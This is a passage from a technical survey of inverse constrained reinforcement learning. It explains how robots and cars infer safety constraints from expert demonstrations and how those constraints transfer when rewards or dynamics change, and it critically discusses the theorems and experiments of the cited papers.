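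Exploration makes the problem worse. Most reinforcement-learning policies include some randomness, so over time the learner visits every state it can reach. The constraint that best separates the learner from the expert then forbids every state the expert did not visit. This does no harm while the robot's goal is the door, but it would prevent the robot from reaching the window if sent there.

Kim and colleagues therefore use demonstrations of several tasks in the same environment. If a second expert enters the corner to reach the window, the corner must be safe. If neither expert crosses the spot where the vase stands, although doing so would save both of them time, there is stronger evidence that the spot is unsafe. The approach assumes that the tasks have the same dynamics and constraint and differ only in reward.

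### A game between policies and a constraint

Kim and colleagues formulate the inference as a game. One player chooses a constraint from a set of candidates, trying to make the learner's cost exceed the expert's by as much as possible. Another chooses a policy that earns as much reward as it can while costing no more than the expert does under that constraint. After each round, the constraint player takes into account all the policies so far. With $K$ tasks there are $K$ policy players, and the game becomes

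$$\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K}\;\max_{\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K\ge0}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J_{r_k}(\pi_k^E)-J_{r_k}(\pi_k)+\lambda_k\big(J_c(\pi_k)-J_c(\pi_k^E)\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi_k^E$ is the expert's policy in task $k$. All tasks have the same constraint $c$, but each has its own Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_k$, since the necessary price differs between tasks.

For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that training under at least one of the constraints from the successive rounds produces a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert. That policy's true cost exceeds the expert's by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. The expert need not be optimal, but the true constraint must be among the candidates. The guarantee covers only the reward the expert was pursuing.

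One of two further results about new rewards gives a condition under which the demonstrations determine the constraint completely, apart from its scale. The cost of each action in each state is an unknown number, so the learner needs a distinct expert for each state-action pair. On a 10-by-10 grid with four moves, that is 400 experts. Each must be optimal for its own reward and give up some reward because of the constraint, and none may behave like a mixture of the others. Kim and colleagues consider this requirement too demanding and also unnecessary, since an agent only needs the right constraint in the states it will visit while pursuing its rewards.

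The other result is weaker but asks for less. Suppose that tasks come at random from a fixed distribution and that there are $N$ candidate constraints. The learner then needs a number of tasks of the order of

$$K\;\ge\;\log\!\Big(\frac{N}{\delta}\Big)\,\frac{(2T)^2}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $T$ is the length of an episode. With probability at least $1-\delta$, one of the learned constraints then works well on average for tasks from the same distribution. Policies trained under it exceed the expert's true cost by at most $3\epsilon T$, plus a term that shrinks with the number of rounds, and fall short of the expert's reward by at most $2\epsilon T$.

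These are averages over tasks, so a constraint that fails badly on a few tasks can still satisfy the theorem. The numbers are also far from practical. For episodes of 1,000 steps and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, the guarantee permits 30 more units of cost per episode than the expert incurs, which is more than the usual limit of 25 in Safety Gymnasium. The factor $(2T)^2/\epsilon^2$ in the required number of tasks is then 40 billion. The theorem therefore shows why additional tasks help, but not why a handful might be enough.

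### Ten tasks in one maze

In Kim and colleagues' main experiment, ten tasks were enough to infer the constraint. They used a maze whose walls the Ant robot could walk through, at a cost of 1 for every step spent inside a wall. Each task had its goal in a different cell of the rightmost column, and the robot started at the top or bottom of the left side. The learner received expert demonstrations for all ten tasks but no map of the walls.

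A constraint network trained on one task predicted walls that did not exist, and these would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training ten separate networks and taking the average or maximum of their outputs did not help. This would be expected if each network marks most of the area off its own route as forbidden, because the false walls then outnumber the routes known to be open. A single network trained on all the demonstrations together approximately recovered the maze. The learner's policies matched the experts' reward and violations after one round of the game, but recovering the walls took more rounds.

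The experiment shows how badly a constraint learned from one task can transfer. It is less direct evidence that a constraint learned from many tasks transfers well, because it tested no goals beyond the ten in the training data. The tasks also suited the method, since ten routes to one side of a maze cover much of its floor.

Later work chooses which tasks the experts perform, which Kim and colleagues did not do. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents an algorithm that repeatedly selects start and goal states for the next demonstration to reduce its uncertainty about the constraint. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a method for controlling robots through language, collects demonstrations of each example task, and the unsafe region affects the best path in half of them. In the vase example, the expert would have to go around the vase on some crossings, and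 the vase would be far from the route on others.

The game has become a common framework. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses it as a step in training functions that keep a controller within a safe region. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) notes that many inverse constraint learning algorithms can be understood as solving this game, and argues that they recover a backward reachable tube rather than the failure set, a difference that matters when the dynamics change.

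### When the expert's reward is unknown

All the inferences so far compare what the expert did with what would have earned more reward, so they require knowing the expert's reward. For a driver, that would include the destination and how much the driver minds arriving late. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that doesn't require this knowledge. It relies on the fact that in a CMDP a mixture of safe policies is also safe, because its expected cost is a weighted average of theirs. The method describes each demonstrated policy by its expected totals for a few features, such as time spent close to another car, and allows a new policy only if its totals are a weighted average of the demonstrated ones.

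If the true costs are linear in these features, every policy the method allows is safe, even if the experts were far from optimal. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set of policies is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions. The method is therefore conservative. Suppose time near the vase is the only feature, and one expert spends 2 seconds there per crossing while another spends 6. The method allows a policy that spends 4 seconds there and rejects one that spends 7. It also rejects one that spends 1, because the demonstrations don't rule out a requirement to stay near the vase.

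Kim and colleagues object that Lindner and colleagues' method forces the learner to replay what the experts did, so it cannot generalise and may do very poorly on a new task. The objection holds when the features count every state and action separately. In Lindner and colleagues' grid experiments, picking the best demonstrated policy worked exactly as well as their method, except when the dynamics changed. With coarser features, the objection is too strong. In a driving simulator, the method learned from cars turning left and right at an intersection. It then performed well and drove safely when going straight ahead, which no demonstration had shown. It also stayed safe when the other drivers changed from defensive to aggressive, while baselines that learned a penalty instead of a constraint were often unsafe.

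However, the car needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well. When the optimiser could not find an allowed policy, the car waited in front of the intersection, which is safe but earns no reward. The method also requires someone to choose features that capture the danger without identifying the route. If the features are too detailed, the constraints permit only the demonstrated routes, and if they leave out the danger, the safety proof no longer applies.

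Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, instead infer the reward and the constraint together. Their method, transferable constraint learning, first finds an overall reward that explains the demonstrations and then splits it in two:

$$r=r_{\text{task}}+r_{\text{constraint}}.$$

The designer specifies which features the task part of the reward may use, such as the distance to the goal. The algorithm then uses the task part to explain as much of the expert's behaviour as possible within those limits. The remainder becomes the constraint, which the new agent adds to its own reward with an adjustable multiplier.

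In the main experiment, a simulated robot carried an object on a tray and had to keep it from tilting by more than 15 degrees. The demonstrations used a bar, and the tests included two new objects. Jang and colleagues report success rates of up to 89.1%. Anwar and colleagues' method did about as well as the other leading baselines when the start and goal positions resembled those in the demonstrations, but its success rate fell sharply with new objects. Jang and colleagues suspect that the constraints it learned still contained parts of the original task. In a separate test, the constraints from their own method barely correlated with the true task reward, while those from the other methods correlated highly with it. After further practice, a real robot arm that had learned from demonstrations with a bar also carried a T-shaped object.

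This division depends on how complete the list of task features is. If the expert also cared about saving energy and the list did not include energy, that preference would become part of the constraint, and the robot would apply it to tasks where energy does not matter.

### Which part of a path was unsafe

A path with a higher reward than the expert's must break the constraint somewhere, but the reward does not show where. If a robot drives straight through the vase, most of its positions along the way are harmless. Anwar and colleagues' method lowers the network's output at every position on the path and relies on the demonstrations to raise it again at positions the expert also visited. In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Peng and Billard (2024) found that this can leave even demonstrated states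 marked as forbidden.

One approach infers constraints by learning from positive and unlabelled examples. Demonstrated states are known to be safe, while the states on a high-reward path have no label. The algorithm marks an unlabelled state as unsafe only if it is farther than a set distance from the nearest demonstrated states, then trains a classifier on the demonstrated and unsafe states. It also keeps the unsafe states from earlier rounds so that the classifier continues to label them unsafe.

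The distance determines how cautious the result is. At zero, the method forbids nearly every state the experts did not visit, as Scobee and Sastry's unrestricted learner did. Even a carefully chosen distance can cause the method to mark a lot of safe space as unsafe. In a simulated test where a robot arm had to avoid tall cylinders, one version found 99.9% of the unsafe space, but only 42% of the space it marked as unsafe was actually unsafe. Peng and Billard used the same version to learn to keep a robot away from four cups. The robot still avoided the cups after they moved the starts and goals, but they illustrate this with example paths and do not report a failure rate. A goal close to a cup could have fallen inside the safe space wrongly marked as unsafe.

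Some constraints depend on what the agent has already done. A robot may, for example, have to stay out of a blue zone until it has passed through a green one. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) extends Kim and colleagues' game to such constraints. Its constraint player searches for a formula by recombining and mutating candidates written in temporal logic, a language with operators such as "always" and "until". The policy player then learns to satisfy the formula, with a record of its progress added to the state. One learned formula put the minimum distance from a red zone at 0.205, compared with a true value of 0.2.

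Cho and colleagues tested transfer to larger spaces with rearranged zones, to differently shaped surfaces and to tilted holes into which a robot had to insert a peg. The methods of Anwar and colleagues, Jang and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues all violated the true constraint in more than 85.9% of episodes. These methods could not represent a rule about order, so the true constraint was not among their candidates and Kim and colleagues' guarantee did not apply. The new method had the lowest violation rate on every task, but it still violated the constraint in 63.3% of episodes on the peg task. Most of these violations were small, but a single step slightly out of bounds counts as a failed episode. Cho and colleagues also blame the Lagrangian training, which sometimes accepts a violation in return for reward, so learning an accurate constraint does not ensure that the robot will obey it.

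### Violations during inference

To infer a constraint from demonstrations, the learner usually has to violate it, even though the expert never needs to. In each round, the learner's policy tries behaviour that the current estimate of the constraint allows, and early estimates allow almost everything. Without a simulator, these violations would happen in the real environment. For example, the learner would have to break real vases to find out that the expert was avoiding them. Some methods use only recorded data, but that data has to include behaviour that may be unsafe.

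Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use only safe demonstrations. They first train a model of the dynamics on the demonstrations. They then take a short stretch of a demonstration, change the expert's actions slightly at random, and use the model to predict the result. They score the changed version by adding its predicted reward to an estimate of the reward still obtainable afterwards. If it scores higher than the original, it probably breaks the constraint, because otherwise the expert could have done the same. This inference would be certain if the model were perfect and the expert perfectly optimal. They train a constraint network to rate these higher-scoring paths as unsafe and the demonstrated ones as safe.

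The researchers compared this with ICSDICE, a method that also learns from recorded unsafe behaviour. In four simple mazes, they measured the overlap between the predicted and true unsafe regions as a share of the area the two cover together. The overlap averaged 0.71 for the new method and 0.43 for ICSDICE. For both methods, they marked the 15% of positions with the highest scores as unsafe, so the comparison tests whether a method puts the unsafe region in the right place but not whether it gets the size right. A planner using the learned constraints violated the true constraint on 4% to 9% of steps with the new method and on 14% to 21% with ICSDICE. Even when given the true constraint, the same planner violated it on up to 6% of steps because the robot cut corners.

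These tests varied the starting position but did not introduce a new reward, so they measure the quality of the constraint more than its transfer. The method still requires the expert's reward function, and it keeps its imagined paths close to the demonstrations because its dynamics model becomes unreliable farther away. It can therefore locate a vase that an expert walked around, but not one in a part of the room that no expert came near.

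## Penalties and constraints under changed rewards

Suppose a robot has learned to avoid a vase on its way to a door, and its next task has a different reward. The designer can carry over what the robot learned as a fixed penalty, which the program adds to the new task's reward, or as a constraint, for which the algorithm computes a new penalty in each task. The two can produce identical behaviour in the source task, so the choice matters only once the reward changes.

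### Folding the constraint into the reward

The inference game of Kim and colleagues has three levels, since the learner searches for a cost function, a multiplier and a policy. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that it can often do without the multiplier. The policy responds only to the product $\lambda c$. If the candidate cost functions include every positive multiple of each candidate, a search over $c$ alone already covers all possible products. What remains is

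$$\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi}\;\; J_{r-c}(\pi^E)-J_{r-c}(\pi).$$

This is inverse reinforcement learning, the standard way to infer a reward from demonstrations, except that the learner already knows the reward $r$ and only has to find the correction $-c$.

Anwar and colleagues' network could not be used this way because its output stays between 0 and 1. Hugessen and colleagues gave theirs an unbounded output, discouraged negative costs, and added a term that pulls the cost of demonstrated behaviour towards zero. They also trained separate critics for reward and cost. In tests on five simulated robots, their best version earned significantly more reward before the first violation than Anwar and colleagues' method. It also violated the constraint in fewer episodes, and the difference was significant on three of four summary statistics. For each robot, they tuned only the cost network's learning rate.

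The comparison does not isolate the effect of dropping the multiplier, because the two methods used different reinforcement-learning algorithms. When Hugessen and colleagues rebuilt the older method on their own algorithm, it performed poorly. Results also varied a lot between runs, but the simpler method is at least competitive.

A follow-up, *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, applied the method to a small robot car that earns reward for speed and has to infer from demonstrations that it should stay in the right-hand lane. On the larger of two simulated tracks, the learned correction nearly doubled the time the car spent in its lane, compared with the speed reward alone. A hand-designed reward kept the car in its lane for longer, but the car hardly moved. The trained policy also managed a few turns on a real track. None of these experiments changed the reward after the correction was learned.

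### How a new reward outbids the correction

In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared learning corrections with learning cost functions in theory. Many corrections or cost functions can fit the same demonstrations, so the researchers asked how many samples a learner needs before its estimated set of fitting solutions is close to the true set. Ignoring constants, their bound for cost functions is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is about 11 for a discount of 0.7 and 10,000 for 0.99. Both are upper bounds, so the real difference may be smaller.

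The extra samples are needed to identify the actions that would have earned more than the expert's, because the cost function must forbid those actions. A correction only has to make the expert's behaviour the best available, whatever the reason.

Yue and colleagues illustrate the drawback with two paths. In the source task, the unsafe path has a reward of 2 and the safe path has a reward of 1, but the expert takes the safe one. A correction of −1.5 at the unsafe state explains the expert's choice, since it lowers the unsafe path's total to 0.5. In the target task, the rewards are 2.5 for the unsafe path and 0.5 for the safe one. With the same correction, the unsafe path's total is 1, which is still more than 0.5, so the agent takes it. A hard constraint that forbids the unsafe state makes the agent take the safe path in both tasks.

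The demonstrations could not have prevented this mistake. They show that the penalty must be more than 1, the difference between the two paths in the source task, but not whether it is more than 2, as the target task requires. An expert in the source task would behave the same way with a penalty of 1.1 as with a penalty of a million.

In a numerical version on a small grid, the goal reward is 10, the discount is 0.7 and the correction is −3. At the decisive cell, the unsafe move is worth 1.9 and the safe move 2.4. Yue and colleagues then raise the goal reward to 20 and make some moves on the safe route unreliable, which raises the value of the unsafe move to 6.8 and the safe move to 4.0. The higher reward alone would make the unsafe move more valuable, since the safe move would be worth only 4.8 even if the safe route were reliable. A correction of −3 keeps the agent on the safe route only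 up to a goal reward of about 12.

Hugessen and colleagues anticipated this problem, noting that their learned cost equals the one from the three-level game up to a constant factor, so a designer can transfer it as a constraint and compute a new multiplier for the target task. In the two-path example, any multiplier above 1.33 would make a learned cost of 1.5 large enough. Yue and colleagues' criticism therefore applies to reusing the correction at its old size, not to learning it by the simpler method.

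However, not every correction can become a constraint. A bonus of 1.5 on the safe path explains the expert's choice just as well as a penalty on the unsafe path, but it does not identify the unsafe state. Yue and colleagues' definition permits such bonuses, while Hugessen and colleagues discourage them by pushing the learned cost towards positive values.

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) concludes that, under certain conditions, a learner can ignore the constraints and recover a modified reward that accounts for them. But if the reward can take any form, the recovered reward does not generalise to new dynamics and arbitrary cost limits.

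### A penalty large enough for every task

An obvious remedy is to make the penalty so large that no reward can outweigh it. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, calculated how large that is for tasks without discounting in which entering an unsafe state ends the episode. The reward for entering one must be lower than

$$\min\Big\{R_{\min},\;(R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\Big\}.$$

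$R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step, and $D$ is the longest time an episode can be expected to last. $C$ measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. It is 1 in a deterministic environment and approaches 0 as outcomes depend more on chance. With a reward below this bound, the best policy for any task whose rewards stay between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ also has the lowest possible probability of failure.

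If each step gives a reward of −0.1, the goal gives 1, episodes last up to 50 steps and the environment is deterministic, the bound is −55. If the goal gives 15 instead, the bound is −755. A designer who knows the highest reward of all future tasks could therefore choose one penalty for all of them, but Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that large penalties slow learning. Their algorithm estimates the bound from the rewards and values the agent has seen so far, and lowers the estimate as the agent learns more. It does not carry a penalty between tasks.

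A fixed penalty also cannot express a soft limit. In the vase example with a limit of 0.1, the best policy takes each route half the time, but no penalty makes the robot do so. At a penalty of 10, both routes score equally, so the penalty does not determine how often the robot goes straight. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves the same for a small minimisation problem, where every penalty leads to a solution that either violates the limit or stays much further within it than required.

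They also argue that penalties rarely transfer between problems because their effect depends on the scale of the other terms in the objective. A limit transfers more naturally because it is in the same units as the thing it limits. "At most one broken vase in ten crossings" means the same whether the door is worth 10 points or 1,000. Anyone can also check whether the robot meets this limit, whereas a penalty of 10 does not specify a number of broken vases to check against.

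Some methods penalise only the part of the cost that exceeds the limit. But according to *CSPO* (2026), they often need large or problem-dependent penalties, which can make the agent too conservative.

### What the transferred constraint protects

Yue and colleagues prove that a cost function inferred under a hard constraint keeps the agent out of a certain region in the target task. The inferred cost there is above zero and the limit is zero, so no policy that ever enters the region is allowed, however much reward it would earn.

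The region consists of actions that violate the constraint in both tasks, but the proof counts an action as a violation only if it would have earned more reward than the expert's choice. Breaking a glass lamp by the window is therefore outside the region if the source task gave the robot no reason to go near the window, even though breaking it would have been just as wrong in that task. The result protects against violations that were attractive in the source task and remain so in the new one, but not against those that only the new reward makes attractive. Kim and colleagues address this second problem by using demonstrations of several tasks, which give experts more occasions to show what they avoid.

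With a soft constraint, the guarantee no longer holds. A limit above zero permits some visits to costly states, and discounting makes later visits count less toward the limit, so the exact size of the inferred cost matters. Suppose there is no discounting, the true cost of a cell is 1, and the limit is 0.8. A learned cost of 0.85 explains why the expert avoids the cell, because it also exceeds the limit. If the move into the cell succeeds only 90% of the time in the target task, the expected learned cost of trying it falls to 0.765, so the move is allowed even though its expected true cost of 0.9 exceeds the limit.

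Even so, a learned cost is more robust to a change of reward than a correction is. Yue and colleagues tested this in a grid with a limit of 0.015, changing only the reward at the goal. The correction kept the agent safe at goal rewards of 1, 1.2 and 1.4 but failed from 1.6 upwards. The learned cost kept it safe up to 2, the highest value they tried. Their proof of safety in the soft case requires that the dynamics stay the same and that the source task's best policies remain optimal in the target task, so it does not cover sending the robot to a different goal.

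Safety alone would be easy to achieve by forbidding everything the expert did not do. Yue and colleagues therefore also bound how far the inferred cost can lead to a worse policy than the true one. Their proof gives

$$\varepsilon=\frac{1}{2\eta}\left(d\,\sin\theta+\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon_1}{\sigma}}\right)^{2}.$$

Here $d$ is the error in the inferred cost, $\theta$ measures how much the two sets of dynamics differ, and $\varepsilon_1$ is the loss under the new reward with the old dynamics. The constants $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the problem. The true constraint must be the same in both tasks, and policies must be random enough to visit every allowed state.

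This bound is informative about changes in dynamics but not in reward. If only the reward changes, $\varepsilon_1$ is already the loss in the target task, so the theorem assumes the quantity it is meant to bound. The bound is also loose, because $\sigma$ shrinks exponentially as rewards grow or the discount approaches 1.

The dependence on $\theta$ comes from having one expert in one environment. For ordinary rewards, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives guarantees that hold for any dynamics if the demonstrations cover sufficiently different dynamics.

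### Four gridworlds and a running robot

Yue and colleagues' main experiment uses four 7-by-7 grids with a hard constraint. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach another without entering forbidden cells. In the source tasks, it moves at random 5% of the time and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. In the target tasks, it moves at random 10% of the time and the rewards are 2, 7, 7 and 15 respectively.

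The correction matched the expert sooner in the source tasks but led to unsafe policies in the target tasks, where the inferred cost functions reduced violations to zero and earned about as much reward as the expert. These results support the theory, but the grids are a severe test for a fixed penalty and a mild one for a constraint, because the goal stayed in place and only its value rose. Multiplying the correction by the same factor would have cancelled that change. The experiment therefore shows that a constraint is insensitive to reward scale, but not how well it works when the agent has to go somewhere new.

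Another test used a simulated two-legged robot that must not run too far backwards. In the target task, the researchers multiplied the rewards by 1.1 and added noise to the robot's observations. The correction again failed to prevent violations, and the inferred cost did better. The noise may have contributed more to the failure than the reward change, which was only 10%.

### Reusing old policies with a new multiplier

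If the constraint stays fixed and the multiplier has to change, the agent needs to find the new multiplier without long and possibly unsafe practice. Feng and colleagues do this with successor features, which separate the outcomes of a policy from the rewards the task assigns to them.

The method describes each step by a list of features $\phi$, such as whether the robot has reached the door and whether it has broken the vase. The reward and the cost are weighted sums of these features, with weights $w_r$ and $w_c$. For each old policy $\pi$, the agent learns the expected discounted totals of the features after an action,

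$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\phi_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big].$$

These totals are the successor features, $\psi^\pi$. In any task with the same dynamics, the policy's value is $\psi^\pi\cdot w_r$ and its expected cost is $\psi^\pi\cdot w_c$, so evaluating the policy under a new reward requires new weights but not a new estimate of $\psi^\pi$.

Suppose the straight path has discounted totals of 1 for reaching the door and 0.2 for breaking the vase, while the detour has 0.8 and 0. The detour's total for the door is lower because it gets there later. With a reward of 10 for reaching the door, the two paths are worth 10 and 8 before any penalty, as before, and the robot switches to the detour at a multiplier of 10. With a reward of 20, they are worth 20 and 16, and the robot switches at 20. If it kept the old multiplier of 10, the straight path would be worth 18 after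 the penalty, compared with 16 for the detour, so the robot would break the vase. The stored totals are enough to calculate all of this before the robot moves.

Feng and colleagues' algorithm starts with a multiplier of zero and finds the old policy with the best reward minus priced cost in the target task. It then updates the multiplier as a Lagrangian method would. (The update rule as printed has the reward value where the cost value belongs.) With suitably shrinking steps, the multiplier converges to the best one for mixtures of the old policies. At least one such mixture has to satisfy the constraint in the target task. The agent then chooses

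$$\pi(s)\in\arg\max_a\;\max_i\;\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot(w_r-\lambda w_c),$$

which means that it considers every action under every old policy and takes the best. It can follow one policy in one part of the room and another elsewhere, and it recalculates the multiplier as it goes.

Feng and colleagues also bound how far this approach falls short of the best policy for the target task. The bound grows with the difference between the tasks' rewards, the difference between their multiplier-weighted costs, and the error in the multiplier. It applies to reward minus weighted cost as a single quantity, so it does not guarantee that the agent stays within the cost limit. The agent also cannot reproduce a mixed policy, such as taking the straight path half the time, because it always picks the highest-valued action.

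In the largest experiment, an agent went through 128 tasks in a grid of four rooms with traps. The values of the objects it could collect changed from task to task. The other two experiments used a robot arm with different target positions and a Safety Gym robot with buttons, one inside a trap. The new method generally had the fewest failures of the transfer methods. CPO and another safe algorithm that learned each task from scratch did not converge in the time allowed.

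In the four rooms, Feng and colleagues also compared the estimated multiplier with fixed values of 0, which ignores cost, and 1, which subtracts it from the reward without scaling. Both fixed values led to more failures. Failures also rose when they estimated the multiplier less often, but stayed well below those with either fixed value. This supports re-estimation, though the fixed values were weak baselines and the experiment included no large fixed penalty. A trap had a cost of 0.1, while an object could give a reward of up to 1, so even a multiplier of 1 imposed only a small penalty.

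The agent still entered traps while learning, partly because it chose random actions 12% of the time in the four rooms. When the researchers turned this exploration off halfway through the 128 tasks, failures almost stopped. Failures also occur because the agent has to learn each new task's weights from the rewards and costs it observes.

The method also depends on its features. If they do not register a broken lamp, no choice of weights can penalize it. Newer methods reduce the need to choose features by hand. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes forward-backward representations, which learn a compressed description of the states a policy will visit and can in theory represent any reward. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) explains that with methods based on successor features, an agent can often get a near-optimal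 policy for a new reward by solving a simple regression. A constrained task would still need its own multiplier. The stored totals are predictions of where a policy leads, so they are valid only while the dynamics stay the same.

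## Learned constraints under changed dynamics

A rule such as "do not touch the vase" still applies when the dynamics change, but constraints inferred from demonstrations often depend on the expert's dynamics. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues show that such a constraint can forbid additional states that are dangerous only for a robot that moves as the expert did.

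### Failure and the point of no return

Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall. The failure set, in which the car has hit the wall, is the same for every car. The backward reachable tube also includes the states from which a crash is unavoidable, so it depends on the brakes. A car travelling at speed $v$ and decelerating at $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. At 10 m/s, that is 10 m with brakes that decelerate the car at 5 m/s², and 20 m with brakes half as strong. A car travelling at this speed 15 m from the wall is therefore outside the tube with the stronger brakes and inside it with the weaker ones.

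Many rules of careful driving describe a tube, the set of states from which failure is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging onto a highway, where cars need to keep a larger distance at high speed and in bad weather. A collision is a failure in any weather, but the weather changes how early it becomes unavoidable.

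Control theorists compute the tube from a safety value function. In the form used in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), it is

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\;\max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $\ell(s)$ is the margin between the state and failure, such as the distance to the wall, and $f$ gives the next state. $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the car will ever have if it always takes the best action, and the tube is the set of states where $V(s)$ is negative. For the car 15 m from the wall, $V$ is $15-10=5$ with strong brakes and $15-20=-5$ with weak ones. The margin $\ell$ is the same with either set of brakes, because the dynamics $f$ affect only $V$.

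### Why demonstrations cannot separate the two

An expert who never hits the wall also never enters the tube, because a crash would follow. An expert who stays out of the tube never hits the wall, because the tube contains the failure set. "Avoid failure" and "avoid the tube" therefore permit exactly the same policies and have the same best policy. No number of safe demonstrations can show which of the two constraints the expert had in mind.

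Qadri and colleagues also prove which one an ideal version of Kim and colleagues' inference game would choose. In the first round nothing is forbidden, so the learner's partly random policy visits every state. The classifier that best separates the learner's states from the expert's gives each state the score

$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

where $\rho$ is how often each of them visits the state. Inside the tube the expert's frequency is zero, so the score is infinite. Outside it, the score is finite as long as the expert sometimes goes there. After one round, the algorithm forbids exactly the tube.

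The proof assumes that the expert visits every safe state, but real experts leave gaps even over many tasks. More data can close these gaps but cannot shrink the tube to the failure set. The proof also assumes that failure is certain from any state inside the tube. But the tube is defined to include states from which only the worst possible disturbance, such as a gust of wind, would cause a failure, and an expert could pass through those states unharmed in calm weather.

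Qadri and colleagues compare the failure set to a reward and the tube to a value function. A value function makes it easier to find a good policy because it already accounts for later steps, but it is harder than a reward to reuse under different dynamics. A constraint inferred this way is closer to a safety critic than to a rule such as "don't break vases".

### Two cars and a round obstacle

To test the theory, the researchers simulated a car that had to drive around an obstacle of radius 1. The car moves forward at a speed of 0.6 by default, and its controls can steer it and change that speed. The agile version can change its speed by up to 1.5 in either direction and turn at a rate of up to 1.5. For the less agile version, both limits are 0.7. A disturbance can also push the car at up to 0.6 along each axis. When facing the obstacle, the agile car can back away at 0.9, slightly faster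 than the disturbance can push it even diagonally, while the less agile car can back away at only 0.1.

For each version of the car, Qadri and colleagues trained experts on about 200 combinations of start and goal. These experts knew where the obstacle was. The researchers then ran Kim and colleagues' algorithm for five rounds and computed the true tubes separately. The agile car's tube was hardly larger than the obstacle, while the less agile car's was clearly larger, and each learned constraint resembled its own car's tube. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to areas that the demonstrations covered poorly. They judge the resemblance from plots, since their numerical scores compare the learned constraints with the obstacle itself.

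The agile car also suggests why the difference went unnoticed. According to Qadri and colleagues, research on constraint inference commonly uses agile systems, for which the tube and the failure set are almost the same. A robot that can stop just before a boundary has little need to keep its distance, so its demonstrations reveal the boundary itself. The constraint that Anwar and colleagues transferred from a four-legged robot to two other robots may be an example.

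### Weak brakes and strong brakes

Suppose an algorithm infers a constraint from a driver with weak brakes, and the constraint forbids driving at 10 m/s within 20 m of a wall. A car with strong brakes could stop from that speed in 10 m, so the constraint keeps it out of 10 m of road that it could safely use at 10 m/s. If this car starts 15 m from the wall at 10 m/s, it violates the constraint immediately, so no policy can satisfy the constraint, even though the car could stop 5 m short of the wall.

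In the opposite direction, a constraint inferred from strong brakes forbids only the last 10 m. Whether this is enough for a car with weak brakes depends on how the car uses the constraint. If it plans ahead with a correct model of its own brakes, it starts braking 20 m from the wall and stops in time. If it only checks whether its current state is forbidden, it keeps its speed until it is 10 m away and hits the wall at $\sqrt{10^2-2\times2.5\times10}\approx7.1$ m/s.

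This contrast is an inference from the definition of the tube, not a published result. Qadri and colleagues consider only agents that find a new policy under their own dynamics. Even these agents are not automatically safe, because an agent without a model of its brakes has to learn about them by practising and may crash while practising.

Their analysis of transfer compares the tubes of cars with three degrees of agility and includes no experiment. A constraint from a fully agile car equals the failure set, so it doesn't restrict a less agile car unnecessarily, but a constraint from a less agile car makes a more agile one too cautious. Their further conclusion that a constraint from a moderately agile car makes a non-agile one too cautious does not seem to follow. They assume that the moderately agile car's tube lies inside the non-agile car's. Any policy that keeps the non-agile car out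 of its own tube therefore also keeps it out of the smaller one, so the transferred constraint rules out nothing that the car could safely do. In the braking example, likewise, the car with weak brakes has to start braking at 20 m whether it inherits the 10 m constraint or knows only about the wall. Demonstrations from the most agile system available are therefore the best ones to transfer, provided the new agent works out its own stopping distance.

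### Taking the dynamics out of the constraint

Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations under several dynamics, inferring a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. For the two cars, this leaves the 10 m constraint, so the result approaches the failure set only if some demonstrator can stop almost instantly. Cars with different strengths help more. If one brakes well and another swerves well, there can be fewer states where failure is unavoidable for both than for either one alone.

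The procedure also removes any false alarm that the constraints don't all share, but it permits a dangerous state if even one constraint misses it. If five constraints each independently missed 5% of the failure set, the combined constraint would miss about 23%.

Qadri and colleagues also suggest inferring the constraint from features that do not depend on the dynamics, instead of from the full state. If the only feature is the distance to the wall, the algorithm cannot forbid a distance of 10 m at high speed and allow it at low speed. A driver who sometimes parks right next to the wall visits every distance except zero, so the algorithm forbids only contact. If the driver never parked within 5 m of the wall, the algorithm would still forbid the last 5 m. They add that the target system must be able to match the expert's behaviour on these features.

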